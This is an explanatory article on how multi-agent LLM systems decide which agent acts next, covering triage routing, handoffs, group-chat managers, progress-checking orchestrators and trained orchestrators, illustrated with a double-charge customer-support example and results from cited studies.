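# How multi-agent AI systems decide which agent responds: central orchestrators and peer-led coordination

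## What is decided when several agents could respond?

A multi-agent AI system is a program in which several agents, each running a large language model (LLM), share the work of answering a user or completing a task. Developers build these systems for jobs such as customer support, software engineering and research. After each incoming message and each step of work, the system has to select which agent acts next. In some designs a single component, the coordinator, makes that choice, while in others the agents make it among themselves.

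Which agent responds matters because an agent that lacks the right tools or the relevant part of the conversation will answer badly, however good its model is.

### What an agent is, and why a system has more than one

An LLM alone takes in text, produces text and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent runs the model in a loop with instructions, tools (functions the model can call, such as one that looks up an invoice) and a context (the text the model reads on each pass). *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the loop into steps: the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant memories, reasons, plans, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, and writes the outcome to memory. For example, a billing agent might receive a customer's complaint and call a tool to fetch the invoices. If the tool returns two identical charges,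 they become part of the context for the next pass.

That loop doesn't require a second agent, but Qi and colleagues argue that a broad job can strain a single agent because its instructions start to conflict and its context fills with material that most steps don't need. *Architecting and building multi-agent systems*, a chapter of a Manning handbook for developers, recommends fewer than ten tools per agent because each added tool lengthens every call to the model. A company may also want to restrict a tool that could be dangerous if misused, such as one that refunds customers, to a single agent with narrow instructions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Orchestration and handoffs*, lists this kind of isolation among the few good reasons to add a specialist, along with a more readable trace, which is the record of messages, tool calls and scheduling decisions in one run.

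The same guide advises starting with one agent, because splitting the work early adds more prompts and approval steps and may not improve the results. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools only when it needs them, can raise quality while reducing cost and delay. A system therefore needs a way to choose which agent responds only if its developer has decided that one agent isn't enough, and that decision may be wrong.

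### Two messages from one customer

A support system might have three agents. The billing agent reads invoices and payment records. The account access agent finds out why a login fails and sends reset links. Only the refunds agent can return money. A customer writes, "I was charged twice and now I can't log in."

A customer might report a second charge and a locked account in the same message. The system could reasonably start with the billing agent, because someone should confirm the second charge before anyone refunds it, or with the account access agent, because the customer is locked out right now. It could also run both at once, unless the problems share a cause. If a payment check locked the account, the billing agent's findings will explain the lockout. Sending the message straight to the refunds agent would probably be misrouting, which means assigning a message to the wrong agent.

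A few minutes later the customer writes again: "yes, do that."

This message names no topic, so it can't be matched against a description of billing, account access or refunds. If the previous reply offered to refund the duplicate charge, the message belongs to the refunds agent, and if it offered a reset link, the message belongs to account access. If one reply made both offers, "that" could mean either or both, and asking the customer a short question is better than risking a wrong guess about money. A decider that reads only the newest message has to guess, even with a stronger model, because the information it needs is in the previous reply.

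Sometimes even the transcript isn't enough to choose the right agent. Suppose the refund has just gone through, but the confirmation hasn't reached the customer yet, so only the system's own records show that the refund is done. A system that relied on the transcript would choose the refunds agent again, which might then issue a second refund.

### The scheduling decision

The choice in each of these cases is a scheduling decision: which agent acts next, or whether the system should stop or ask the user. It has the form of a function:

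*f*(*u*, *c*, *D*, *s*) → one agent, several agents, a question to the user, or stop

Here *u* is the latest user input, which is empty when the system is partway through its own work. The conversation context *c* consists of the messages, tool results and saved state available to the decider. *D* is the set of agent descriptions, often just a name and a sentence each. The system state *s* is the surrounding program's record of which agent last controlled the conversation, which actions are still running, how many rounds have passed, and which agents may act.

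The system evaluates this function many times in one conversation. After the customer's first message, it might return two agents, billing and account access. Once billing confirms the duplicate charge and account access restores the login, the function returns a question asking the customer whether the company should refund the second payment. If the customer replies "yes, do that," the reply can now refer only to the refund, so the function returns the refunds agent. After that agent issues the refund, the function returns "stop."

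Real deciders rely on some of these inputs much more than others. Microsoft's documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building multi-agent systems, includes a round-robin selector that divides the round number by the number of agents and uses the remainder to pick the next one. It uses *s* and ignores the content of the messages. A second sample is meant to read the last message and move from a researcher agent to a writer agent once the researcher reports that it has finished. As printed, the code never makes this move, because it converts the message to lower case and then searches it for a phrase with a capital "I". Rules written in code can be wrong, but they are easy to inspect, which makes it possible to spot mistakes like this one.

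The toolkit also lets a developer have another LLM choose which agent responds, using written guidance on who should go when. *f* is then not strictly a function, because identical inputs can produce different choices on different runs. It is closer to a probability distribution over the possible outputs.

Stopping a run needs as much design as starting one. One of Microsoft's samples ends a run when a reviewer agent's message contains the word "approve"; another sets a hard limit of four agent messages in case the model in charge doesn't end the run sooner. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the coordination of agents into five sub-decisions: when to create a new agent, whom to delegate to, how agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. In a curated pool of 84 works, Zhang found no method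 that explicitly trains the stopping decision by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding good outcomes. Delegating and stopping are part of the scheduling decision. Creating an agent changes *D*, while communicating and combining results happen outside that decision. Zhang doesn't list asking the user as a separate sub-decision, though a support system would almost certainly need to do so.

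### Who decides, who reads and who replies

A multi-agent system's control structure determines who picks the next agent, and its communication structure determines who can read whose messages. The two can differ completely, but descriptions of these systems often conflate them.

The managed group chat shows this best, because every agent reads every message but one component decides who responds. *AutoGen* (2023) described an early toolkit for LLM agents in which a manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects its response and broadcasts that response to everyone. Microsoft's current version works in much the same way. Each agent keeps its own session, and the orchestrator copies every new message into all of them before the next turn. If the three support agents were in such a chat and billing reported the duplicate charge, all three would receive the report. The refunds agent would then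 have what it needs to act, but it would do nothing until the manager selected it.

In a handoff, one agent transfers the conversation to another, which is then responsible for the next reply. In Microsoft's handoff design, agents broadcast their messages to one another, much as in the group chat, but there is no central manager. The agent holding the conversation decides whether to pass it on.

In the handoff design, agents share nearly all of the conversation, including user and agent messages but not tool results. If the billing agent's lookup shows two charges and the agent writes only "I'll pass you to refunds", the refunds agent does not receive that result. A claim that all agents share the conversation is therefore worth checking against what the software copies.

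The usual formal description doesn't capture this distinction. Qi and colleagues define a system's organisation as a graph whose points are agents and whose lines are communication links, then classify systems by where decision authority lies. The graph alone doesn't determine where that authority lies, because a fully connected system can have a single manager or none. Microsoft's handoff documentation in effect describes two graphs over the same agents, a mesh for sharing messages and a separate set of permitted transfers. A developer can allow only the returns agent to hand over to the refunds agent, and every agent will still receive the messages.

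Another decision is which agent writes the reply, and OpenAI treats this as the first design choice to make. In a handoff, the specialist agent takes over and replies to the customer itself. When the specialist is used as a tool instead, a main agent calls it like a function, gets a result back and writes the reply. The specialist may then see only the part of the conversation that the main agent passes along.

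This affects where a reply like "yes, do that" goes. If the refunds agent made the offer and still owns the conversation, the reply can go straight back to it without the system judging the topic again. Microsoft (2026) gives this as a reason to choose handoffs, since an agent that needs follow-up information should receive it directly. But keeping the same owner is also a scheduling rule, and it fails when the customer adds another problem, as in "yes, do that, but I still can't log in". Microsoft's own homework-help sample instead sends each new question first to a triage agent, a coordinator that assigns incoming messages to specialists. The triage agent also receives the earlier conversation, and whether a bare "yes" reaches the right specialist depends on how well it interprets that history.

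### From central control to peer control

The main designs range roughly from those in which a coordinator makes every choice to those in which the working agents make them all.

| Design | Who chooses the next agent | What the working agents read | Who answers the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with agents as tools | The orchestrator, at every step | What the orchestrator passes on | The orchestrator |
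| Ensemble agent | Nobody beforehand: several agents get the same input | That input | The ensemble agent, by selecting or merging answers |
| Managed group chat | The manager, at every turn | The whole conversation | Depends on the application |
| Triage, then handoff | The triage agent first, then the current owner | Usually the conversation so far | The specialist |
| Handoff among peers | The agent that holds the conversation | Usually the conversation so far | The agent that holds the conversation |
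| Bidding | The agent with a task and the agents that bid for it | The announcement, then the task if they win | Depends on the application |

The ordering of the most centralized systems is approximate. For example, an ensemble agent fully controls the answer but barely chooses among agents.

Handoffs are only partly peer-led, because agents choose among transfers that the developer has permitted beforehand. By default, Microsoft's Python version lets every agent hand over to every other, but a developer can remove links until an agent can only carry on or pass the conversation to one specific other agent. AgentNet, a research system that Qi and colleagues describe, is more peer-led because every agent has its own routing component and decides locally where a task should go. Many systems combine central and peer-led coordination, with a coordinator setting the overall plan and agents free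 to arrange the details.

Developers can now get much of this range ready-made. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced stable versions of five patterns, including group chat, handoff and "magentic", in which a manager is given a goal and a set of specialists and decides how to use them. The research that Zhang collected leans towards central control, with 18 centralised and 13 hierarchical entries, compared with four swarms of near-identical agents working in parallel. Zhang chose the works for their relevance to training, so these counts do not cover the whole field. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) reports that teams often choose a pattern because it sounds sophisticated, and recommends the simplest one that could work.

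Peer-led coordination is much older than LLMs. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, called the matching of tasks to idle processors "the connection problem" and solved it by negotiation. A node with a task announces it, suitable nodes bid, and the first node awards the contract. Any node could take either role, and a node that already knew the right contractor could send it the task without bidding, though the contractor could refuse. In blackboard systems, specialist programs instead read and add to a shared store of partial results. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, traces these systems to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that was developed between 1971 and 1976.

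## How does a triage agent choose who handles a message?

A triage agent chooses a specialist based on a written description of each one. Unlike the nodes in Smith's contract net, the specialists don't bid for the work, and they usually aren't consulted before they receive it.

### One decision from start to finish

Agent Squad, an open-source toolkit that began at AWS Labs, shows the steps clearly because its whole prompt is public. When a message arrives, the toolkit collects the conversation so far from all the agents and labels each reply with the name of the agent that wrote it. It puts this history into a prompt with the agents' names and descriptions, and an LLM picks one agent. AWS Labs' *Bedrock Classifier*, the documentation for the component that makes this choice by default, specifies that the answer contains the user's input, the selected agent and a confidence number. To get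 an answer in this format, the toolkit offers the model a tool with those three fields but never runs it. Some models can't be forced to use the tool, and their answers may be less consistent.

Even a well-formed answer can name an agent that doesn't exist, so the program should check the name before it sends anything. In Symfony's *Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a guide for PHP developers, a fallback agent responds whenever the orchestrator picks an undefined agent. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) describes a stricter check, in which code deletes unknown and duplicate entries. If the model identifies a topic but doesn't name the right agent, the code looks the agent up in a fixed table.

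The program then sends the message to the chosen agent. According to *How it works* by 2FastLabs, which now maintains Agent Squad, this agent loads its own past exchanges with the user but not those of other agents. If no agent fits, the decider can return "unknown". In Symfony's example, a general assistant handles this case and receives a request for a pasta recipe.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* combines most of these steps in one model call. Its triage agent is an ordinary agent whose tools are handoffs to technical support, sales and order management. When a customer asks about a delivery date, the triage agent calls the order management handoff. This design is simpler to build, but the basic version gives the developer no confidence score to use.

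### Rules, classifiers, similarity search and LLMs

A fixed rule, such as a list of keywords for each agent, can make the choice without an LLM and takes the least computation. Symfony's billing agent has the keywords "invoice", "payment", "billing" and "subscription", but in Symfony's design an LLM applies the list. This helps because a literal search would find none of the four words in "I was charged twice and now I can't log in."

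Similarity search handles different wordings better. It converts each message into a list of numbers called an embedding, then compares it with the embeddings of stored examples or agent descriptions. Messages with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the example of "why did you charge me twice" and "I see a duplicate payment", which should both reach billing. *KumbhDoot* (2026), which describes a public-service assistant for mass gatherings, matches each query against about 520 examples in English, Hindi and Marathi. But people who use similar wording may need different things. A customer who wants a double charge explained and one who wants the money back may write nearly the same sentence, and only the second needs the refunds agent.

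A trained classifier learns from messages that people have labelled with the right destination. A prompted LLM needs no labelled messages and can read earlier messages in the conversation along with the newest one. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared these approaches on two public collections of single messages. ATIS contains questions about flights, and CLINC150 covers 150 intents, or purposes, in ten domains.

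| Decider | What it uses | Cost per message | Accuracy on ATIS | Accuracy on CLINC150 | Work to add an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Keywords or conditions that a developer wrote | Almost nothing | Not tested | Not tested | Write new rules |
| Trained classifier (RoBERTa) | Patterns learned from labelled messages | 2.4 milliseconds on a local machine | 95.9% | 89.1% | Label messages and retrain |
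| Similarity search | Stored example messages | One embedding and a lookup | 86.2% | 75.1% | Add examples |
| Prompted LLM (Claude Haiku 4.5) | A list of intents in the prompt | About one second and a fortieth of a cent | 84.1% | 88.5% | Add a line to the prompt |

The LLM scored poorly on ATIS partly because of how the collection is labelled. It has compound intents such as "flight+airfare", and the model often returned a sensible combination that wasn't the official label. But a simple classifier based on word counts reached 95.2% on ATIS, so an LLM is hard to justify when the set of agents is stable and there are plenty of labelled messages.

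Most teams adding agents to a new product are not in that position. Rodrigues and Vas trained a classifier on 75 of the CLINC150 intents and then tested it on messages from the other 75. It scored 0% because it could only output labels it had seen in training. The LLM scored about 94% on both halves once it had the right list of intents. A triage agent with a fallback also needs to recognise messages that fit no intent. The LLM recognised 85.6% of these, compared with 58.1% for the trained classifier.

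Developers often combine routing methods so that the one that needs the most compute runs last. Ema's *Categorize Conversations and Route Agent* looks for an exact match with an example query, then applies any fixed rules, and calls an LLM only if neither step determines the route. KumbhDoot's router, which serves crowds of pilgrims, checks for emergency phrases before it does any similarity search.

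### Descriptions and overlap

A prompted LLM's only information about an agent comes from the agent's description and the conversation. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who writes, "My badge doesn't work anymore, what should I do?" The office management agent handles desks, meeting rooms and office spaces, while the tech support agent handles computer malfunctions and application errors. In many companies office management would be the right choice, but neither description mentions badges and "doesn't work" sounds technical, so the orchestrator will probably choose tech support.

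The obvious remedy is to write better descriptions, but developers get conflicting advice about how. OpenAI recommends keeping handoff descriptions short and concrete, while 2FastLabs' *Agents overview* recommends making them as detailed as possible, with examples and an explanation of how each agent differs from the others. Trombino and colleagues compared short, generic descriptions with longer, specific ones, using 140 questions and seven agents, each assigned to a different company department. The orchestrator chose correctly 43.6% of the time with generic descriptions of about 120 characters, and 68.6% of the time with descriptions of about 1,000 characters that summarised each agent's own documents. The longer descriptions tripled the amount of text the orchestrator read.

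However, an agent's description can be too detailed. Trombino and colleagues point out that listing every possible request would eventually copy each agent's knowledge into the orchestrator's prompt, including material that should stay private. Descriptions also go out of date, and AWS advises developers to require an update to the agent's registry entry with every release.

Trombino and colleagues' solution is for the orchestrator to send the question to all the agents when it isn't confident. Each agent searches its documents and replies only that it can or can't help, which partly resembles the contract net. Accuracy rose to 87.1% with the short descriptions and 95.0% with the long ones. With the short descriptions, the test took 567 seconds instead of 106. The questions suited the method, since the researchers designed each one to be answerable by a particular agent. Searching documents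 wouldn't help with a message like "yes, do that," because its meaning depends on the earlier conversation.

Overlap between descriptions is harder to fix than a missing detail. If the billing agent "helps with charges" and the refunds agent "resolves payment problems", a double charge fits both descriptions, and making them longer may only increase the overlap. OpenAI's guide reports that some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. For the support system, useful descriptions would say that the billing agent investigates charges and never returns money, and that the refunds agent acts only on a charge that the billing agent has confirmed.

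### What happens as agents are added

Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, measured routing on a workplace assistant with 110 agents and 584 tools. They asked three LLMs to pick the right tools from sets of 10 to 110 agents. The LLMs scored above 90% at every size on requests that named the tool, such as "send a Gmail". They did much worse on requests that only described the need, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 58% with 10 agents to 42% with 110.

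That score is F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen tools that were valid) with recall (the share of valid tools that the model chose). It is stricter than most users would be, since someone who wants to email a team needs only one email client, even if two would work. With all 110 agents, the model still found at least one valid tool for 69% of requests. But precision also fell, from 68% to 60%, so the decline is real. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the older GPT-5.1 throughout, but its scores fell in the same way.

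Gillespie and Perry recovered some of the loss by using similarity search to shortlist the 20 closest tools and letting the LLM choose among them. This raised the score with 110 agents from 42% to 52.5%. On 1,435 real requests labelled by linguists, the score rose from 28% to 44%. Much of the improvement came from the model sending fewer specialist requests to general-purpose agents. These mistakes fell from 19% of its choices to 4%. A developer who adds a general assistant as a fallback should therefore check how often it receives requests that belong to specialists.

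Better descriptions helped much less here than in Trombino and colleagues' test. Adding examples and tags gained about four points when the model chose among 110 agents and less than one when it chose among individual tools. This is probably because the assistant includes services that do the same job, such as Gmail and Outlook, and a description of Gmail can't show which one a particular employee uses.

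### Two requests in one message

Agent Squad's output format lets the model name only one agent, even when a message needs two, such as "I was charged twice and now I can't log in." The prompt tells the model to mark requests with several parts as low confidence, but the model must still choose one agent or none. If it chooses billing, the customer stays locked out until someone raises the login problem again.

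Messages with more than one intent may be common. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, cites an internal Amazon dataset in which about 52% of utterances were of this kind. The share could be quite different elsewhere, including in customer support.

Kim and colleagues' health system returns a list of agents instead of just one. They tested it on 120 Korean questions that each combined two to four requests, such as reviewing a blood pressure trend and recommending a change of diet. It chose exactly the right set of agents for 94.2% of the questions. A version limited to one agent per question covered a third of the agents needed. That low result was almost inevitable, because a single agent could answer only one of the questions.

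The answers improved less than the routing did. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score from the main LLM judge rose from 1.695 to 1.797, and serious failures remained about as frequent. Running several agents doubled the cost and took 31% longer. The extra cost and time may be justified when the second request concerns a locked account, which the billing agent has no tools to fix, but they are less clearly justified when one agent could give a passable answer to both requests.

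### Staying with an agent or choosing again

After the first message, the system can route every new message afresh or keep sending messages to the agent that already has the conversation, a policy called sticky assignment. Developers don't always get sticky assignment automatically. In *Sessions and agent handovers approach*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes saving the conversation and finding that each new message still went to the router first. The fix was code that looked up the last active agent, and OpenAI suggests much the same in its toolkit's documentation.

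Routing every message gives the system more chances to make a mistake. If a triage agent is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of routing ten messages in a row correctly (0.95¹⁰). With sticky assignment, it routes only once, so a conversation that stays on one topic has a 95% chance of being with the right agent throughout.

Sticky assignment and re-routing misroute the same number of messages on average: half a message per ten-message conversation. Re-routing spreads the mistakes over four conversations in ten, while sticky assignment concentrates them in one in twenty, where all ten messages go to the wrong agent. Sticky assignment works better if the wrong agent can notice the mistake and pass the conversation on, and worse if customers often change the subject.

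The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. A triage agent that misreads a customer's phrasing once will probably misread it again, so errors would cluster in certain conversations and more than 60% of conversations would have none. Accuracy may also fall as a conversation gets longer. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing between different LLMs rather than between specialists, found misrouting in 12.7% of conversations of up to four turns and about 19% of those with five to twenty. If accuracy were 95% for the first five messages and 90% for the next five, the chance of ten correct choices would drop to about 46%.

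Longer histories can also cause problems. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), also about choosing between LLMs, describes how a long earlier answer can outweigh a new, unrelated request. Kim and colleagues deal with this by ignoring the history when a question with several parts makes sense without it.

Some systems compromise between the two policies. NVIDIA's *Sticky Routing*, which also chooses a model, fixes the choice only once the classifier is confident, and can also wait a set number of turns first. It never fixes a fallback choice, so a brief problem can't determine the rest of the conversation. vLLM's *Session-Aware Agentic Routing* (2026) blocks any switch while tool calls are in progress and allows a new choice after a long pause or a change in what the messages call for. An equivalent rule for the support system would keep the refunds agent in place until the refund had either gone through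 or failed.

Agent Squad chooses an agent afresh for every message, but it tells the model to keep the previous agent when the user writes something like "yes" or "ok". Suppose the billing agent has confirmed the duplicate charge and offered a refund, and the customer replies, "yes, do that." Under this rule, the reply goes back to the billing agent, which can't issue refunds. If the model picks the refunds agent instead, that agent loads its own empty history and sees the reply without the offer. The developer has to let the billing agent hand over the conversation or include the offer when the message goes to the refunds agent.

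### When to ask the customer

Sometimes the history really is ambiguous. Suppose the last reply offered both a refund and a reset link, and the triage agent estimates a 70% chance that "yes, do that" means the refund. It can guess or ask. Let *p* be the probability that the best candidate is right. Asking is better when

(1 − *p*) × cost of misrouting > cost of asking

Suppose a triage agent has a 70% chance (*p*) of picking the right agent, a misroute wastes five turns, and asking a question takes one. Guessing would waste 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 turns on average, so the triage agent should ask. It should keep asking until *p* reaches 80%, where guessing would waste one turn on average, the same as a question takes.

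The rule assumes that the customer's answer settles which agent should handle the message. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies how agents learn user preferences, proves a version in which the answer can be wrong, and a higher error rate weakens the case for asking. If the customer's answer misleads the system one time in ten, asking takes 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 turns on average and no longer has an advantage over guessing.

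A single penalty for misrouting is also too crude, because an unwanted refund moves money while an unwanted reset link is only a nuisance. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a method for deciding whether a robot should carry out an instruction, question it or refuse, sets a separate penalty for each kind of mistake. The penalty is 5 for acting on an ambiguous instruction, 1 for asking an unnecessary question and 0 for asking a necessary one, so the robot acts only if the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 5/6. If the instruction might be unsafe rather than ambiguous, that probability must be about 95%. A support system could likewise require more certainty before choosing the refunds agent than before choosing the account access agent.

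All of this depends on *p* matching how often the model is right. If a model reports 0.95 for nearly every message but is right 80% of the time, the rule will almost never trigger a question. In Agent Squad, the prompt tells the model to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, while the output format requires a number, and neither is a measured success rate. Derner asked the model ten times and counted the votes, but they were often unanimous, so they did little to distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Combining the votes with separate scores for ambiguity and risk, and fitting the result to labelled examples, worked better. A company with routing logs could do something similar by checking how often the model was right at each confidence level.

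Many systems ask a question whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, without weighing the burden of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that such a threshold needs retuning for every task. Their method estimates how much each possible answer would improve the final decision and asks only if the average gain outweighs the burden. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, on tasks such as choosing flights and diagnosing illnesses. A triage agent using this method wouldn't ask a question if no answer would change its choice of agent, however unsure it was.

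The wording of a clarifying question matters too. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a request for "more context" about a financial figure only got the original question back, and the model then answered wrongly. A question about which period the user meant got the year, which led to the right figure. For the support customer, "Should we refund the second payment, send a reset link, or do both?" would probably be more useful than "Could you tell me more?"

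A triage agent's job can consist mostly of asking questions. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the bank NatWest that questions customers before it classifies a case as fraud, a scam or a dispute. It is hard to classify a case from the opening message alone, because the customer may know only that money has gone. In about 3,000 simulated conversations based on real cases, the agent's classifications were 20% to 30.6% more accurate than those of the bank's old phone menu, depending on the LLM. The agent can also return "inconclusive", and a separate agent directs customers who show signs of vulnerability to another channel, such as a phone line to a specialist team.

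## How does an orchestrator decide who acts next over many steps?

A triage agent chooses a specialist before any work is done. An orchestrator chooses an agent, reads the result and then chooses again, so it can recover from a bad first choice and use information that wasn't available when the message arrived.

### The loop

The orchestrator starts with a plan, which may be a written list of steps or just the model's reasoning before its first choice. It picks an agent and sends it a task, with whatever context the task seems to need. When the result comes back, the orchestrator moves on to the next task, asks for the work again with better instructions, changes the plan, or stops and answers the user. Each pass through this loop is one scheduling decision and adds a result to the conversation context *c*.

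The orchestrator normally keeps the user's messages, the plan and every agent's results, while a worker may see only its own task. This keeps the worker's context short and keeps private material away from agents that don't need it. But a worker can't tell when the orchestrator has left out something important. If the refunds agent receives only the instruction "refund $40", it can't know that the customer paid with two different cards.

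### Agents as tools

The simplest orchestrator is an ordinary agent whose tools include other agents. In OpenAI's toolkit, the developer gives each specialist a tool name and a description, and the main agent's model receives these along with any other functions it can call. The model chooses the next agent by calling it, without a separate scheduling component, and ends the run by writing a reply instead of another call. OpenAI recommends this design when the main agent should combine the results itself, or when a specialist has a small, well-defined job such as summarising a text.

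If the support system works this way, the run for the customer with the double charge and the failed login might go as follows.

| Round | The orchestrator's decision | What the agents receive | What the agents return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call billing and account access at once | Billing: the customer's ID and a request to look for duplicate charges. Account access: the ID and a request to find out why the login fails | Billing: two identical charges of $40. Account access: a fraud check locked the account after the second charge |
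| 2 | Call account access again | Billing's finding, and an instruction to lift the lock if the finding explains it | The account is open |
| 3 | Reply to the customer | Nothing | Nothing |

The second round depends on both results from the first, because the account access agent had no information that the second charge was a duplicate and the billing agent had none about the lock.

The orchestrator then writes one reply, which tells the customer that the login works again and asks whether to refund the second $40. When the customer answers "yes, do that," the message goes to the orchestrator, which still has its offer in context. The orchestrator calls the refunds agent with the amount and the transaction number. The refunds agent doesn't receive the customer's answer, so it relies on the orchestrator having interpreted it correctly.

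### Group chat managers

In a managed group chat, every agent reads every message, so the manager only has to choose who speaks next. Microsoft's toolkit lets a developer make that choice with a fixed rotation, rules in code or an LLM.

A rotation can waste turns. In one of Microsoft's samples, a copywriter agent and a reviewer agent alternate for up to five turns. The reviewer approves a slogan on the fourth turn, but the copywriter still gets a fifth, in which it thanks the reviewer and repeats the slogan.

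Rules in code can react to the content of messages. The sample that stops when the reviewer's message contains "approve" would have avoided that last turn. But it only searches for the word, so "I can't approve this yet" would also end the chat.

An LLM would probably tell those two messages apart. Microsoft's sample prompts an LLM manager to start with a researcher, have a writer produce the final answer, and finish only after both have contributed. The wording of such instructions can matter. *AutoGen* reports a pilot study of 12 hand-written tasks in which a prompt that framed the choice of speaker as role-play led to more successes and fewer model calls than one based purely on the task. Twelve tasks are too few to settle which wording is best, especially for newer models.

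A developer can also write a custom manager, but then has to set the round limit and stopping condition inside it. Microsoft warns that any limits set in the usual place will have no effect, so a chat may run much longer than intended if the developer misses the warning.

Sharing everything also gives the agents a lot to read. Suppose each message is 300 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If every speaker reads all the earlier messages, the agents read a total of 57,000 tokens in a 20-message chat and 234,000 in a 40-message chat. An LLM manager that reads the chat before each choice roughly doubles these figures. In the support example, even the account access agent would read the customer's payment details.

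### Magentic: a manager that checks progress

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents that browses the web, reads files, and writes and runs code. Its orchestrator checks whether the work is progressing, which neither of the previous designs requires. The orchestrator chooses among four workers, and the chosen worker selects the specific action, such as clicking a button, so the orchestrator doesn't have to pick from dozens of possible actions at every step.

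The orchestrator keeps two records. One, the task ledger, covers the whole job and lists facts given in the request, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Keeping guesses separate lets the team use information from the model's memory without treating it as confirmed. For the support customer, the given facts would be the complaint about two charges and the failed login. The invoices and account status would be facts to look up, and a reasonable guess would be that one event caused both problems.

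Once it has listed these, the orchestrator reads the descriptions of its workers and adds a plan that assigns each step to one of them. The plan is in ordinary language and serves as a hint, so neither the orchestrator nor the workers have to follow it exactly.

The progress ledger covers only the current round. It consists of the answers to five questions, and the orchestrator has to judge the state of the work before it names the next agent. In simplified form, one round looks like this:

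```
magentic_round(task_ledger, chat):

    if rounds == max_rounds:
        return final_answer(task_ledger, chat)
    rounds = rounds + 1

    # The manager's model fills in the progress ledger:
    satisfied   = is the request complete?
    looping     = is the team repeating itself?
    progressing = is the team getting closer to the goal?
    next_agent  = who should act next?
    instruction = what should that agent do?

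    if satisfied:
        return final_answer(task_ledger, chat)

    if looping or not progressing:
        stalls = stalls + 1
    else:
        stalls = 0

    if stalls > max_stalls:
        if resets == max_resets:
            return final_answer(task_ledger, chat)
        resets = resets + 1
        stalls = 0
        revise the facts, guesses and plan in task_ledger
        clear every agent's context
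    else:
        reply = send(instruction, next_agent)
        add reply to chat

    continue with the next round
```

The model judges how the work is going, while ordinary code counts the stalls and rounds. Once the stall counter passes its limit, the code forces a new plan to stop the model from repeating a failing approach. But the counter rises only when the model judges that the team is stuck. If it keeps judging that the team is making progress, only the round limit will stop the run.

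Fourney and colleagues set the stall limit at two, which gives the team some room to recover from small errors. An example in Microsoft's version of the pattern sets limits of ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. If the ten rounds cover the whole run, a team that never made progress would replan in rounds four and eight, and its third plan would get only two rounds. A developer who wants to give every plan a fair chance would need a higher round limit.

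Before replanning, the orchestrator considers what went wrong and what it has learned, then updates the task ledger. All the workers then lose their contexts, so they start the new plan without their old mistakes, but also without any useful details that the orchestrator doesn't pass on again. If a worker is searching the web, the worst likely result is a repeated search. But if the refunds agent has already returned the money, the new plan needs to include that fact, and the payment system should have its own safeguard against a second refund.

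When the run ends, the orchestrator reads the full transcript and gives either a final answer or its best guess. A best guess makes sense on a benchmark, where a blank answer scores nothing. In customer support, it would be better to tell the customer that the problem is still open.

Microsoft's version can also pause for a person to approve the plan or send it back with comments. The reviewer sees the proposed plan and, after a stall, the latest progress ledger. This review is on by default in .NET and off by default in Python, so a team that moves its system from .NET to Python could lose the check without noticing.

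Microsoft describes Magentic as the pattern that needs the least manual setup. Its software interface has been stable since July 2026, but that is little evidence of how well the manager will choose. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the pattern is untested outside the original Magentic-One design, which had four specific workers and, in 2024, completed 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. A billing and refunds team would therefore need its own tests.

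### Training an orchestrator

The orchestrators described so far are general-purpose LLMs with written instructions. Researchers have also trained orchestrators with reinforcement learning. The orchestrator attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. This training often leaves the workers unchanged. *E³-Orch* (2026), for instance, updates only the orchestrator and treats the workers as part of its environment.

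Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, trained an orchestrator called Puppeteer. Its action at each step is to choose an agent, where an agent is a combination of a model, a way of reasoning (such as critique or summarising) and a set of tools. One of the agents is a "terminator", and choosing it ends the run. The reward works backwards from the last step, *T*:

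*R*(*T*) = *r* − λ*C*(*T*)

*R*(*t*) = γ*R*(*t* + 1) − λ*C*(*t*) for earlier steps

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a score between 0 and 1 for open-ended work. *C*(*t*) is the penalty for the computation used in step *t*, and it is larger for later steps. The researchers set λ, the weight on this penalty, to 0.1, and γ, which slightly discounts later rewards, to 0.99.

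This reward complicates Zhang's finding that no method explicitly trains the decision to stop. The reward penalizes every extra step, so Puppeteer can learn when to stop without a separate reward for stopping at the right moment. When its agents used large models, Puppeteer ended runs earlier as training went on. With small models, the number of agents per task stayed about the same, and Puppeteer saved computation mainly by choosing agents that needed less of it.

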